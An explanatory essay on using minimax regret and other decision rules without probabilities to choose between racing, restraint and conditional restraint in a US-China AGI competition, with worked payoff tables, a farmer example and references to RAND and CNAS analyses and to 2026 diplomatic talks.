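# Minimax regret and robust decision methods for choosing an AI strategy when a rival's intentions are unknown

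## The choice: race, hold back, or hold back on conditions

Minimax regret and robust decision making are methods for choosing between courses of action when nobody can say how likely the possible outcomes are. Planners use them to decide, for example, how high to build a sea wall. They also apply when a country competing with another to develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) must decide how fast to go. The right speed depends on what its rival will do, which the country does not know.

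The two countries are competing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Definitions differ in detail. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, takes AGI to mean human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, does not settle on a single definition, but most of its contributors have in mind a system that does valuable work at least as well as a person, across many fields and with some autonomy.

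### Three options and three kinds of rival

The contributors to the RAND collection use "race" in different senses, and its editors cite an article that counts five separate AI races between the United States and China. For someone who has to decide, the useful meaning is a choice about pace. Racing means speeding up the development of advanced AI, giving up some safety work, in order to get there first. Restraint means still developing AI, but slowly enough to leave room for safety work, whatever the rival does. Conditional restraint means starting with restraint, monitoring the rival, and switching to racing if the monitors find that the rival is racing.

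A rival's type depends only on its behaviour. A committed racer always races, a restrained rival never races, and a conditional cooperator races unless the other side holds back. A government that races out of fear and one that races out of ambition therefore belong to the same type if neither would ever slow down.

When both countries are already racing, a conditional cooperator can look exactly like a committed racer, because it races in response to the other side's speed. Watching a country race therefore reveals almost nothing about what it would do if the other side slowed.

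### Two ways to be wrong

Misplaced restraint means holding back against a rival that races. The rival then probably reaches AGI first and gains the resulting advantages, which according to CNAS could include faster economic growth, influence over the world's information and new military capabilities. The slower country also remains exposed to the danger it held back to avoid, because an AI system that escapes its makers' control could cause harm beyond their borders.

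A country can also race needlessly, against a rival that would have held back. Both sides then face an avoidable risk of accident and misuse. If the rival is a conditional cooperator, the harm is greater, because the rival speeds up in reply and the country ends up in the contest it feared.

How bad is each error? Informed people disagree, and a good deal hangs on it.

The first possible mistake is misplaced restraint, which could let a rival reach AGI first. CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically give a country geopolitical dominance, because the country would have to apply it to particular tasks more cheaply than by other means, and sometimes that would fail. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that AGI is unlikely to end mutual vulnerability to nuclear weapons. A first strike that reliably disarms a well-prepared nuclear power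 is enormously complex and impossible to rehearse, and the defender can respond with decoys, randomisation and other ways of delivering its weapons. If that is right, a nuclear power that comes second would suffer a painful loss but survive. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe about the technology. A government that wrongly thinks its rival will soon be able to disarm it may attack first, so misplaced restraint could end in war even if Fearon is right about the engineering.

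The disagreement over needless racing is sharper. Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in the same collection that competition pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, and that this is already visible among companies. He adds that the potential harm grows with the power of the systems, from a flawed consumer product to a catastrophic security failure. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments guess at each other's capabilities and intentions and may guess wrong. She argues that a faster and more transparent race would shorten this period. Her argument is weakest in its reliance on transparency, because countries racing for a lead have strong reasons to hide their progress. The collection's editors leave open whether competitive pressure would prevent the openness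 she counts on.

Whether there is a dilemma depends on these disputes. Needless racing is a mistake only if the added danger outweighs the prize. Someone who thinks the danger is slight will want to race against both a committed racer and a restrained rival, and would hesitate only against a conditional cooperator, who races if the other side does. Someone who thinks coming first is worth nothing can hold back against every rival. For people who take both the prize and the danger seriously, and think the danger is larger, the best choice depends on the rival.

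### The decision as a table

Decision theorists lay out a problem of this kind as a table with three parts. The options are the courses of action open to the person deciding, one to a row. The states are the ways the world might be, one to a column. ("State" in this sense means a state of the world and has nothing to do with countries.) In each cell stands a payoff, a number for how good the outcome is when that option meets that state. Here the options are the three strategies, the states are the rival types, and words can stand in for the numbers:

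| | Committed racer | Restrained rival | Conditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Racing** | Both race, and both bear the danger | The country probably comes first; both bear the danger it created | The rival races in reply, and both bear the danger |
| **Restraint** | The rival probably comes first, and the danger is there anyway | Neither side hurries | Neither side hurries |
| **Conditional restraint** | The country starts late, then both race | Neither side hurries; the country pays for monitoring | Neither side hurries; the country pays for monitoring |

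The table treats the rival's type as fixed before the country chooses and outside the country's control. The rival's behaviour can still depend on the country's choice, as the last column shows, because a type is a rule for responding to that choice.

The bottom row looks best if monitoring works. It nearly matches restraint against the two rivals that are willing to hold back, and against a committed racer its only loss comes from starting late. But Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, give reasons to doubt that monitoring would work. Nuclear programmes need facilities that outsiders can observe, whereas civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to examine a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. If monitors miss a race, conditional restraint brings the same loss as plain restraint. If they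 raise a false alarm, the government races needlessly. A rival that is also a conditional cooperator will then race as well, and each government will believe that events have proved it right.

### Risk and uncertainty

Even with the table filled in, the person deciding usually wants a probability for each column before choosing. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not.

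Risk is the easy case, at least in theory. Suppose a town's long river records show a serious flood about one year in twenty. Each flood does $60 million of damage, and a barrier that stops it costs $2 million a year (the figures are invented). The expected loss without the barrier is one twentieth of $60 million, or $3 million a year, so the town should build it. The general method is to multiply each payoff in a row by the probability of its column, add the results to get the row's expected value, and pick the row with the highest expected value.

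In the AI decision, the recipe needs three probabilities that add up to one: that the rival is a committed racer, a restrained rival or a conditional cooperator. There is no long record of earlier AGI races from which to estimate them. The rival also has reasons to disguise its type, and its type may change with its leaders. Advisers can still write down numbers, but if one puts the chance of a committed racer at 20 per cent and another at 70, the recommended strategy may flip, and neither has a record like the town's with which to persuade the other.

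Planners speak of deep uncertainty when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the right model or the value of the outcomes. The AI case arguably involves all three. Kreps and Brundage disagree about the model, since they expect opposite effects from speed. CNAS's caution about turning AGI into power concerns how much winning would be worth.

Several formal rules, including minimax regret, choose a strategy without using a probability for the rival's intentions. Many decision theorists would object that a rational person always has some probability in mind, if only the one their bets would reveal, and ought to use it. They are right that a probability can always be found, but it is much less clear that a decision of this size should depend on one that ranges from 20 to 70 percent depending on the adviser.

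### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The United States and China, the leading AI powers, face this choice most directly. Both governments regard AI as critical to their economic and military strength, according to AsiaOne's *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026), and they quarrel over advanced chips, alleged copying of technology and regulation. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and, according to CNAS, told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. By mid-September the two sides had signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). Later that month they discussed AI during the eighth round of their trade consultations. It was their first AI dialogue under that mechanism, according to a briefing by China's commerce ministry reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

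The year's main result came a few days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, when the two governments agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold another dialogue in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the summit as a whole, though analysts thought the working-level contacts were worth having. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command. The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the contacts as technical and had nothing to announce,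 according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

Much of the incident channel was still undefined. According to 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary on the November agenda, the two sides had yet to settle what counts as a major risk, which incidents each must report and how soon, and what happens if one of them fails to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece on what the dialogue should take up next, still described the talks as scheduled for that month.

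Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had again tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Bessent saw no conflict between the agreement and the restrictions, saying that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. A fourth meeting of the year is due at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

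None of this reveals much about anyone's type. An incident channel requires few concessions, and a committed racer would want one as much as a conditional cooperator would, since neither gains from a misunderstanding over a runaway model. The chip controls are just as ambiguous, because a government would impose them whether it was bent on winning or hoped to slow down later and wanted a lead first.

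### Who "the rival" is

Speaking of "the rival" also treats many actors as one. Companies build most frontier systems, and governments only partly direct them. Kreps and colleagues, in their edited collection, describe both states and corporations as racing toward AGI. In the same collection, Vaynman and Volpe propose a governance cartel of leading states and companies, because states alone could not enforce the standards. Governments are also divided internally. AsiaOne reported that the US Treasury and Commerce departments differed over chip restrictions, though Bessent played down the differences. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that federal cooperation with China might come slowly and that California could go first.

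A rival's type describes the combined behavior of everyone developing AI in that country. If its government sincerely promises restraint while its firms race, the other side still faces a racer. Likewise, the country choosing a strategy can hold back only as far as its government can make its own laboratories slow down.

The shorthand is still useful because the decision is hard even with one rival and three types. What should a country choose if it cannot reliably estimate the probability that its rival is of each type?

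## Four rules for choosing without probabilities

Decision theorists have four classic rules for choosing when probabilities are unknown, and the rules can recommend four different choices from the same table. For example, suppose a farmer has bought a field in a district where nobody has kept weather records. The coming season will be dry, average or wet, and the farmer must choose how to use the field before knowing which. The table gives invented profits for each use, in thousands of dollars.

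| | Dry | Average | Wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lease the field out** | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Sorghum** | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| **Maize** | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| **Rice** | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| **Oats** | 2 | 3 | 7 |

In symbols, w(c, s) is the payoff of option c in state s, so w(maize, wet) is 8.

The farmer can rule out oats, because maize earns more in a dry or a wet season and the same in an average one. In general, option d dominates option c if w(d, s) is at least as large as w(c, s) in every state s and larger in at least one. Decision theorists agree that nobody should choose a dominated option, as the economist Charles Manski notes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026). None of the four remaining uses dominates another, so the farmer needs a further rule to choose among them.

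### The rules at work

**Maximin** means choosing the row whose lowest payoff is highest. In symbols, the chosen c maximises the minimum over s of w(c, s). The lowest payoffs are 4 for leasing, 1 for sorghum, 3 for maize and 1 for rice, so the farmer leases. The statistician Abraham Wald published on this rule in 1945 and 1950.

**The optimism-pessimism index.** The economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced this rule in a three-page note in February 1951, according to Richard Pettigrew's *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020). The farmer picks a number α between 0 and 1 to express optimism, with no help from the table, and scores each row as α times its best payoff plus (1 − α) times its worst. With α at one half, leasing scores 4, sorghum 4.5, maize 5.5 and rice 6.5, so the farmer grows rice. A more cautious farmer would choose leasing if α were below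 one fifth, and maize if it were between one fifth and one third.

**Equal probabilities.** The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed in 1774 that someone with no reason to think one possibility likelier than another should treat them as equally likely. Under this rule, each season has a probability of one third. Leasing then averages 4, sorghum 5.33, maize 4.67 and rice 5, so the farmer grows sorghum.

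**Minimax regret.** Sinn (1980) credits this rule to two people, Jürg Niehans in 1948 and Leonard Savage in 1951. Savage proposed it in a review of Wald's book, because he thought it too pessimistic to consider only the worst case, as Dominitz and Manski recount in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The regret of an option in a given state is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in that state. The rule is to choose c to minimise

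the maximum over s of [ (the maximum over d of w(d, s)) − w(c, s) ].

The inner maximum, over every option d, is the best payoff the farmer could have had in that season: 8 in a dry one, 7 in an average one and 12 in a wet one. Subtracting each payoff from the best in its column gives the regrets.

| | Dry | Average | Wet | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lease the field out** | 4 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
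| **Sorghum** | 0 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| **Maize** | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| **Rice** | 7 | 5 | 0 | 7 |

Maize has the smallest maximum regret, so the farmer grows maize. It is never the best crop, but it comes within $5,000 of the best in every season.

### Why maximin and minimax regret disagree

People often confuse maximin with minimax regret. Under maximin, leasing the farm ranks above planting maize because leasing guarantees 4 and maize only 3. Maize earns twice as much in a wet season, which doesn't affect the maximin ranking but matters a lot under minimax regret, because passing up $8,000 in a wet season is a costlier mistake than any that planting maize can lead to.

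Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, give a starker case with two options and two states. The first option pays 0 in the first state and 20 in the second, and the second option pays 1 and 10. Maximin selects the second option, giving up 10 in the second state to gain 1 in the first. The largest regrets are 1 for the first option and 10 for the second, so minimax regret selects the first. Minimax regret can also select the safer option. If the 10 becomes 19.5, the second option's largest regret falls to 0.5, and both rules select it.

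Maximin can also stop people from learning from evidence. Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, study a person who must judge whether a claim is true, starting from even odds, after one signal of unknown quality. The signal might be perfectly reliable, no better than a coin toss, or anything in between. Under maximin the worst case is always the coin toss, so the person stays at 50 per cent whatever the signal. Under minimax regret the person guards against both trusting a worthless signal and ignoring a good one. After a favourable signal, someone who knew its quality would give the claim a probability between 50 and 100 per cent, and the belief that minimises the largest regret is halfway, at 75. The person still learns more slowly from a long run of good data than someone who knows how good the data are.

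### No rule meets every reasonable condition

Perhaps some other rule would avoid the weaknesses of all four. The mathematician John Milnor tackled the matter by writing down conditions that a sensible rule ought to meet and working out which rules met them, in *Games Against Nature* (1951), a RAND memorandum that became a book chapter in 1954. Six of his conditions, which Maskin (1979) restates in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, cannot all hold together:

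- *Ordering*: the rule ranks all the options, and if x ranks above y and y above z, then x ranks above z.
- *Symmetry*: the names of the options and states make no difference.
- *Domination*: an option that pays more than another in every state ranks above it.
- *Row adjunction*: adding an option leaves the ranking of the existing ones as it was.
- *Column linearity*: adding the same amount to every payoff in one state changes nothing.
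- *Column duplication*: splitting a state into two with identical payoffs changes nothing.

Milnor proved that Laplace's rule is the only one that satisfies the first five axioms. An example with two states shows why. Suppose one option has payoffs of 8 and 2 and another has payoffs of 3 and 7, so each totals 10. Column linearity lets us subtract 3 from both payoffs in the first state and 2 from both in the second without changing the ranking. The first option now has payoffs of 5 and 0, and the second has 0 and 5. They differ only in how the states are labeled, so by symmetry they rank equally. The same argument applies to any two options with equal totals.

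If one option has a higher total than another, we can subtract the same amount from each of its payoffs to make a copy whose total matches the other option's. Row adjunction lets us add this copy without changing how the existing options rank. By domination, the original ranks above the copy, which ranks equal to the other option. The option with the highest total therefore ranks first, and with equal probabilities it also has the highest average payoff.

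But Laplace's rule fails the sixth condition. Suppose the farmer starts to distinguish wet seasons with early rain from wet seasons with late rain, although every use of the field earns the same in both. The rule now assigns a probability of one quarter to each of four states. Sorghum's average drops to 4.25, rice's rises to 6.75, and the farmer switches from sorghum to rice, even though only the description of the weather has changed.

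Maximin violates a different condition, column linearity. If the government promised every landowner a $5,000 grant after a wet season, the farmer would receive it whatever they did with the field. Yet a farmer following maximin would switch from leasing to sorghum, because sorghum's worst payoff would now be 6. Hurwicz's rule violates the same condition. With α at one half, a $10,000 grant after a dry season would move the farmer from rice to sorghum. The rule also violates convexity, another of Milnor's conditions, which requires an even mixture of two equally good options to be no worse than either. If one option pays 0, 0 and 12 in three states and another pays 0, 12 and 0, an even mixture pays 0, 6 and 6. The mixture has the same worst payoff as each option but a lower best payoff, so Hurwicz's rule ranks it below both.

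Minimax regret satisfies column linearity, because a grant raises every payoff in a column by the same amount, including the best, and so leaves regrets unchanged. It violates row adjunction, because adding an option can reverse the ranking of two existing options, even if nobody would choose the new one. The new option may raise the best payoff in some state, which increases every existing option's regret in that state.

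According to Puppe and Schlag, adding an option can change the minimax regret ranking of the existing options only if the new option is strictly better than all of them in at least one state. Putting oats back on the farmer's list would therefore leave the ranking unchanged. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that, for the same reason, a choice made by minimax regret can never be altered by the decoy effect, in which a shop adds a plainly inferior product to make another look attractive.

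The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that any reasonable rule should keep its ranking when the list of options grows. Manski replies in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) that Chernoff never explained why. Manski follows the economist Amartya Sen in arguing that an axiom cannot settle a rule's merits apart from the context of the decision, and adds that when minimax regret selects a single option, no other option dominates it. The reply has some merit, because if regret measures the distance from the best that was possible, a change in what was possible ought to change the regret. It is less reassuring when people disagree about what belongs on the list, as they may well do with AI strategies, because whoever draws up the list then has some power over the answer.

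*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review of decision rules, comes close to treating column duplication as the one condition nobody should give up. It rejects both Laplace's rule and minimax regret, and supports Hurwicz's rule with a theorem by Hurwicz and Kenneth Arrow. They showed that any rule satisfying column duplication, symmetry, a weak form of domination and consistent choice across lists must depend only on each option's best and worst payoffs.

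That theorem can equally be taken as a reason to doubt its assumptions. Suppose there are a hundred states. Option X yields 1 in the first and 12 in the rest, while option Y yields 12 in the second and 1 in the rest. X is never worse than Y and is better in ninety-eight states, but under the theorem they must rank equally because they have the same best and worst payoffs. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves a general version of this conflict. He concludes that every plausible rule depends on how the chooser divides up the states, so the standard objection to Laplace "proves too much".

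### Dividing the choice

So far the farmer has had to put the whole field to one use. Suppose instead that the farmer can split it, with a share x under rice and the rest under sorghum. Regret is then 7x in a dry season, because only the rice falls short, and 11(1 − x) in a wet season, because only the sorghum does. The two are equal, at about 4.3, when x is 11/18. Regret in an average season is lower, at about 3.1. No other division of the field has a smaller largest regret, and planting only maize has a largest regret of 5. The best split includes no maize, the compromise crop, because a mixture of the two extreme crops hedges better.

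Manski gives the general formula for two options, using a health planner who must treat many patients with A or B. The planner knows only that the average outcome under A lies between a lower bound L_A and an upper bound U_A, and under B between L_B and U_B. If everyone receives A, the largest possible regret is U_B − L_A. If everyone receives B, it is U_A − L_B. Provided neither treatment dominates, minimax regret assigns to B the share

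(U_B − L_A) / [ (U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B) ].

The worse the mistake of relying on A could be, the more patients receive B. Maximin instead gives everyone the treatment with the higher lower bound.

Someone who cannot divide a choice can randomise it instead. The farmer could draw lots, with an 11 in 18 chance of planting only rice and a 7 in 18 chance of planting only sorghum. The expected regrets before the draw are the same as for the split field, but afterwards the farmer has a single crop and could still fall $7,000 or $11,000 short. Randomising therefore gives much weaker protection than splitting when the decision is made only once, and a government would find it hard to defend drawing lots over its AI strategy.

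### The case for minimax regret

Manski's argument for the rule starts from his view that experts routinely claim more precision than their data support, a habit he calls "incredible certitude". When two experts make contradictory predictions from different assumptions, he calls the result "dueling certitudes". The term would fit two advisers who put the chance of a committed racer at 20 and 70 per cent. Stronger assumptions make conclusions sharper but less credible, and a full set of probabilities over the states is a strong assumption. Dominitz and Manski complain that analysts often have little credible basis for choosing those probabilities.

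Manski proposes that the planner list every state consistent with the data and well-supported assumptions, discard dominated options, and choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the gap between an option's result and the best result possible in the same state. He does not claim that this choice is optimal. He argues that when no option dominates the others, a choice made by any rule can at most be called "reasonable".

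He also argues that regret weighs mistakes properly. Medical researchers conventionally design trials with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly adopting a new treatment and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, regardless of how much harm each error would do. Over repeated trials, a decision procedure's regret is the probability of an error multiplied by the loss it causes, calculated the same way for both kinds of error.

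Climate economists already apply the rule on a large scale. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, built 100 models of the climate and economy from published components, found the best emissions policy for each, and tested all 100 policies in all 100 models. The policy whose worst-case regret was smallest ended net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. A policy that gave every model equal probability, as Laplace would have done, took nearly thirty years longer. The first policy was faster because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused, on average, four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little. The study fixed each policy from the start, but real governments can change course as they learn.

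### The Bayesian reply

In 1954, three years after his paper on regret, Savage himself moved on from the rule and published axioms under which a rational person must act as if maximising expected utility with some set of probabilities. People who choose this way are called Bayesians. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) presents minimax regret's trouble with added options as an instance of this result, because any rule that departs from expected utility must break some reasonable axiom.

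Bayesians also object, on more practical grounds, that throwing away evidence about likelihood is a mistake. Suppose the farmer's oldest neighbours remember one wet season in fifty years. A farmer using minimax regret would still choose maize, because the regret of 11 from growing sorghum in a wet season counts in full however rare such seasons are. But if a wet season has a probability of one in fifty and the other two kinds of season are equally likely, sorghum earns about $7,400 on average and maize about $3,100, so few farmers would hesitate to grow sorghum.

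The rule does not entirely avoid probabilities either. If a dry season has probability 11/18 and a wet one 7/18, rice and sorghum have the same expected payoff, which is higher than that of leasing or maize. A Bayesian with those probabilities might therefore split the field just as the farmer using minimax regret does. But the probabilities are derived from the payoffs, not from information about the weather.

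Dominitz and Manski accept part of the complaint. They call a person who disregards credible information a "nihilist", and would use evidence to rule states out. This method is crude, because the farmer's whole decision then depends on whether one chance in fifty counts as possible. If the farmer rules out the wet season, sorghum dominates everything else, but if the wet season stays in, the answer is maize.

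Bayesians have a difficulty too, since Savage's axioms do not specify which probabilities to hold. Sinn proposes giving every state the same probability when nothing is known, but this brings back the problem of how to divide up the states.

A compromise is to minimise the largest expected regret across a range of probabilities, an extension that *Maximin Safety* describes. Even loose evidence can then be enough to settle the choice. If the farmer knows only that a wet season has at most one chance in ten, sorghum has the highest expected payoff under every set of probabilities that fits. Its largest expected regret is $1,100, one tenth of its $11,000 regret in a wet season. The next lowest is $4,400, for leasing.

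## A regret table for racing, restraint and conditional restraint

To fill in the table of strategies and rival types, somebody has to put numbers on the prize for winning, the advantage that racing gives and the danger it adds. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, do this with four quantities:

- A is the payoff to the country that develops AGI first.
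- B is the payoff to the country that comes second, which can still adopt the technology.
- x is the probability that a country holding back comes first against one that races. It is less than one half.
- c is the shared risk cost, which both countries bear if either of them races. It covers misuse, loss of control and instability between great powers.

The model has two identical countries. Each chooses its pace once, without knowing the other's choice. Exactly one of them develops AGI, and if both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing it.

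Against a rival that races, racing raises a country's chance of coming first from x to one half. Against a rival that holds back, it raises the chance from one half to 1 − x. The improvement is 0.5 − x either way, and coming first instead of second is worth A − B. Racing therefore gains the same amount whatever the rival does:

r = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

This is the first-mover reward. Let M stand for the average of A and B, which is what each country can expect if both hold back. The expected payoffs are then:

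| | Committed racer | Restrained rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Racing** | M − c | M + r − c |
| **Restraint** | M − r − c | M |

### Two kinds of race

If r is larger than c, racing has the higher payoff in both columns. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get M − c each, although each would get M if both held back.

If c is larger than r, racing is still the better reply to a racer, but restraint is now the better reply to restraint. Mutual racing and mutual restraint are both stable, because neither country gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is possible, provided the countries can verify each other's restraint.

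*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the web forum LessWrong, finds the same switch using a probability of catastrophe in place of c. If catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, mutual restraint becomes stable once the chance of catastrophe passes 10 per cent. If it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a later RAND paper (Root, 2026), begins with a game in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. It also finds conditions for cooperation, but only after adding shared risks that accumulate.

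The dilemma can return when countries invest over many rounds. Abraham and colleagues also study countries that invest in each round until AGI arrives and earn returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose that r is 12 and c is 30, that each country sticks to one pace, and that AGI has a one in ten chance of arriving in any round. On average, nine rounds then pass without it. If a lone racer earns 2 points more per round than it would by holding back, it gains 18 points over those nine rounds, which equals the gap between c and r. If it gains more than that, mutual restraint is no longer stable, even though the danger at the end exceeds the first-mover reward.

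### What a country would regret

In a coordination game, a government should race if its rival races and hold back if its rival holds back, which doesn't help a government that doesn't know which kind of rival it has. Halpern and Pass's *Iterated Regret Minimization* (2008) criticises equilibrium more generally for assuming that players know each other's strategies. In one of its examples, two travellers each claim between $2 and $100 for lost luggage. Each receives the lower of the two claims, plus $2 for whoever claimed less and minus $2 for whoever claimed more. The only equilibrium is for both to claim $2, but travellers who minimise regret, and expect each other to do the same, claim $97. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) applies minimax regret to games where players have no probabilities for one another's types.

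Abraham and colleagues look for equilibria and do not calculate regret. The calculation below extends their report, using only numbers invented for illustration. Let A = 100, B = 40, x = 0.3 and c = 30. Then M = 70 and r = 0.2 × 60 = 12.

| | Committed racer | Restrained rival | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Racing** | 40 (regret 0) | 52 (regret 18) | 18 |
| **Restraint** | 28 (regret 12) | 70 (regret 0) | 12 |

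If the rival races, a country scores 12 fewer points by holding back than by racing. If the rival holds back, the country scores 18 fewer points by racing than by holding back. Restraint is the minimax regret choice because racing needlessly loses more points than holding back against a racer.

Maximin selects racing, because racing's worst payoff is 40 and restraint's is 28. It would do so however great the danger, which is strange for a rule with a reputation for caution. The worst payoffs are M − c for racing and M − r − c for restraint. Both include c because restraint does not spare a country the cost of its rival's racing, so the gap between them is r however large c is.

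The same cancellation is central to a much more elaborate model in Tan (2025), *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, of when countries will deploy AGI once a race is under way. A catastrophe would hit both countries whoever deployed first, so the harm cancels out when a country compares deploying with waiting. Tan uses "suicide region" for the conditions under which countries deploy despite an expected loss, and finds that this region widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

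Tan attributes the contrast with Abraham and colleagues to timing, since they model the choice before the race begins and Tan models a rival that is already accelerating. In the regret table, Tan's assumption keeps the column for a racing rival and deletes the column for a restrained one. Dominitz and Manski warn that listing too few states makes options look dominated when they are not. Restraint is dominated here only if the rival is certain to race. If the rival might show restraint, the choice again depends on c.

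Leaving out c can also make minimax regret favor racing. *Why I think pause is impossible*, another LessWrong essay, applies the rule to a pause in AI development and concludes that countries will defect. It argues that a pausing country's regret grows with the value of a decisive lead, which it assumes is very large, while a defector risks only a limited penalty. A commenter objected that there might be no human winners, since AI systems could end up in control. The author replied that the argument takes that risk seriously, and that the risk doesn't make a pause easier to verify. But verification affects how likely the rival is to cheat, and minimax regret doesn't use likelihoods. The rule depends on the size of the loss from racing needlessly, which will look small to anyone who leaves out the catastrophe.

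### How large the danger must be

In general, restraint's largest regret is r and racing's is c − r, as long as c is larger than r. Restraint therefore has the smaller one when r < c − r, or

c > 2r.

Minimax regret rejects racing only if the shared danger is more than twice the first-mover reward, r. With r at 12 the threshold is 24, and the danger is set at 30, which is not far above it. If coming second were worth 20 instead of 40, r would be 16, the threshold would be 32, and minimax regret would select racing. Narrowing the gap between A and B lowers the threshold. Tan proposes that the winner share the prize, and if this raised B to 60, r would fall to 8 and the threshold to 16.

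Now suppose that c is 20 and everything else is as before. Racing yields 50 against a racer and 62 against a restrained rival, while restraint yields 38 and 70. The largest regrets are 8 for racing and 12 for restraint, so minimax regret favors racing. Because c is still larger than r, mutual restraint would be stable and would give each country 70. Yet two governments that both follow minimax regret will race and get 50 each. The same thing happens whenever c lies between r and 2r.

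A government willing to use a probability can find its answer more directly. Let p be the probability that the rival is a committed racer. Racing gains r for certain. It adds c to the country's costs only if the rival would have held back, which has probability 1 − p, because otherwise the country bears c anyway. The two strategies have equal expected value when r = (1 − p)c, which gives the break-even probability:

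p = 1 − r/c.

With c at 30, the break-even probability is 0.6. The government should race if it thinks the chance that the rival is a committed racer is higher than that, and hold back if it thinks the chance is lower. An adviser who put the chance at 20 per cent would therefore recommend restraint, while one who put it at 70 per cent would recommend racing. If c were 50, the break-even probability would be 0.76 and both would recommend restraint, so advisers don't always need to settle a disagreement about the rival's intentions. This calculation doesn't show whether anyone could know the probability.

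The break-even probability is above one half exactly when c is above 2r. Minimax regret therefore leads to the same choice here as assuming a 50-50 chance that the rival is a racer, even if a government uses it to avoid guessing that probability. This holds for any table with two undominated options and two states, because each option has regret in just one column, so comparing the largest regrets is the same as comparing the equally weighted averages.

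### Adding conditional restraint

Conditional restraint gives the government a third option. Suppose the country loses 3 points to monitoring if its rival is restrained. If the rival races, suppose monitoring and the late start together leave the country 5 points worse off than if it had raced from the start.

| | Committed racer | Restrained rival | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Racing** | 40 | 52 | 18 |
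| **Restraint** | 28 | 70 | 12 |
| **Conditional restraint** | 35 | 67 | 5 |

Conditional restraint is never the best choice against the rival the country actually faces, but its regret is small whichever rival that is, and minimax regret selects it by a wide margin. Its largest regret is the larger of the monitoring cost m and the late-start loss l, so minimax regret selects it when both are smaller than both r and c − r. In this example, m and l could each rise to almost 12 before the choice changed.

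Conditional restraint also has the highest expected value when the chance that the rival is a committed racer is between 30 and 75 per cent. Plain restraint is better below that range, and racing is better above it.

The two approaches can lead to different choices, however. If m and l are both 8, conditional restraint still has the smallest maximum regret, but no probability makes it the best choice on average. Plain restraint has a higher expected value than conditional restraint if the chance of a racer is below two thirds, and racing does if the chance is above five ninths, so at least one of them is always better. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* gives a similar example with three options and three states. The match with a 50-50 guess is therefore specific to the smallest tables.

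These figures hold only if the monitors are always right, which is hard to believe given Vaynman and Volpe's doubts about inspecting AI programmes. If the monitors miss a race, the country gets 25 (restraint's 28 less 3 for monitoring), a regret of 15. If they raise a false alarm, it switches to racing against a restrained rival and gets about 47, a regret of 23. Averaging over such errors, conditional restraint still has a smaller largest regret than plain restraint if the monitors miss fewer than 70 per cent of racers and wrongly accuse fewer than 45 per cent of restrained rivals. Even rather poor monitoring would therefore be worth having if it reduced the payoff by only 3.

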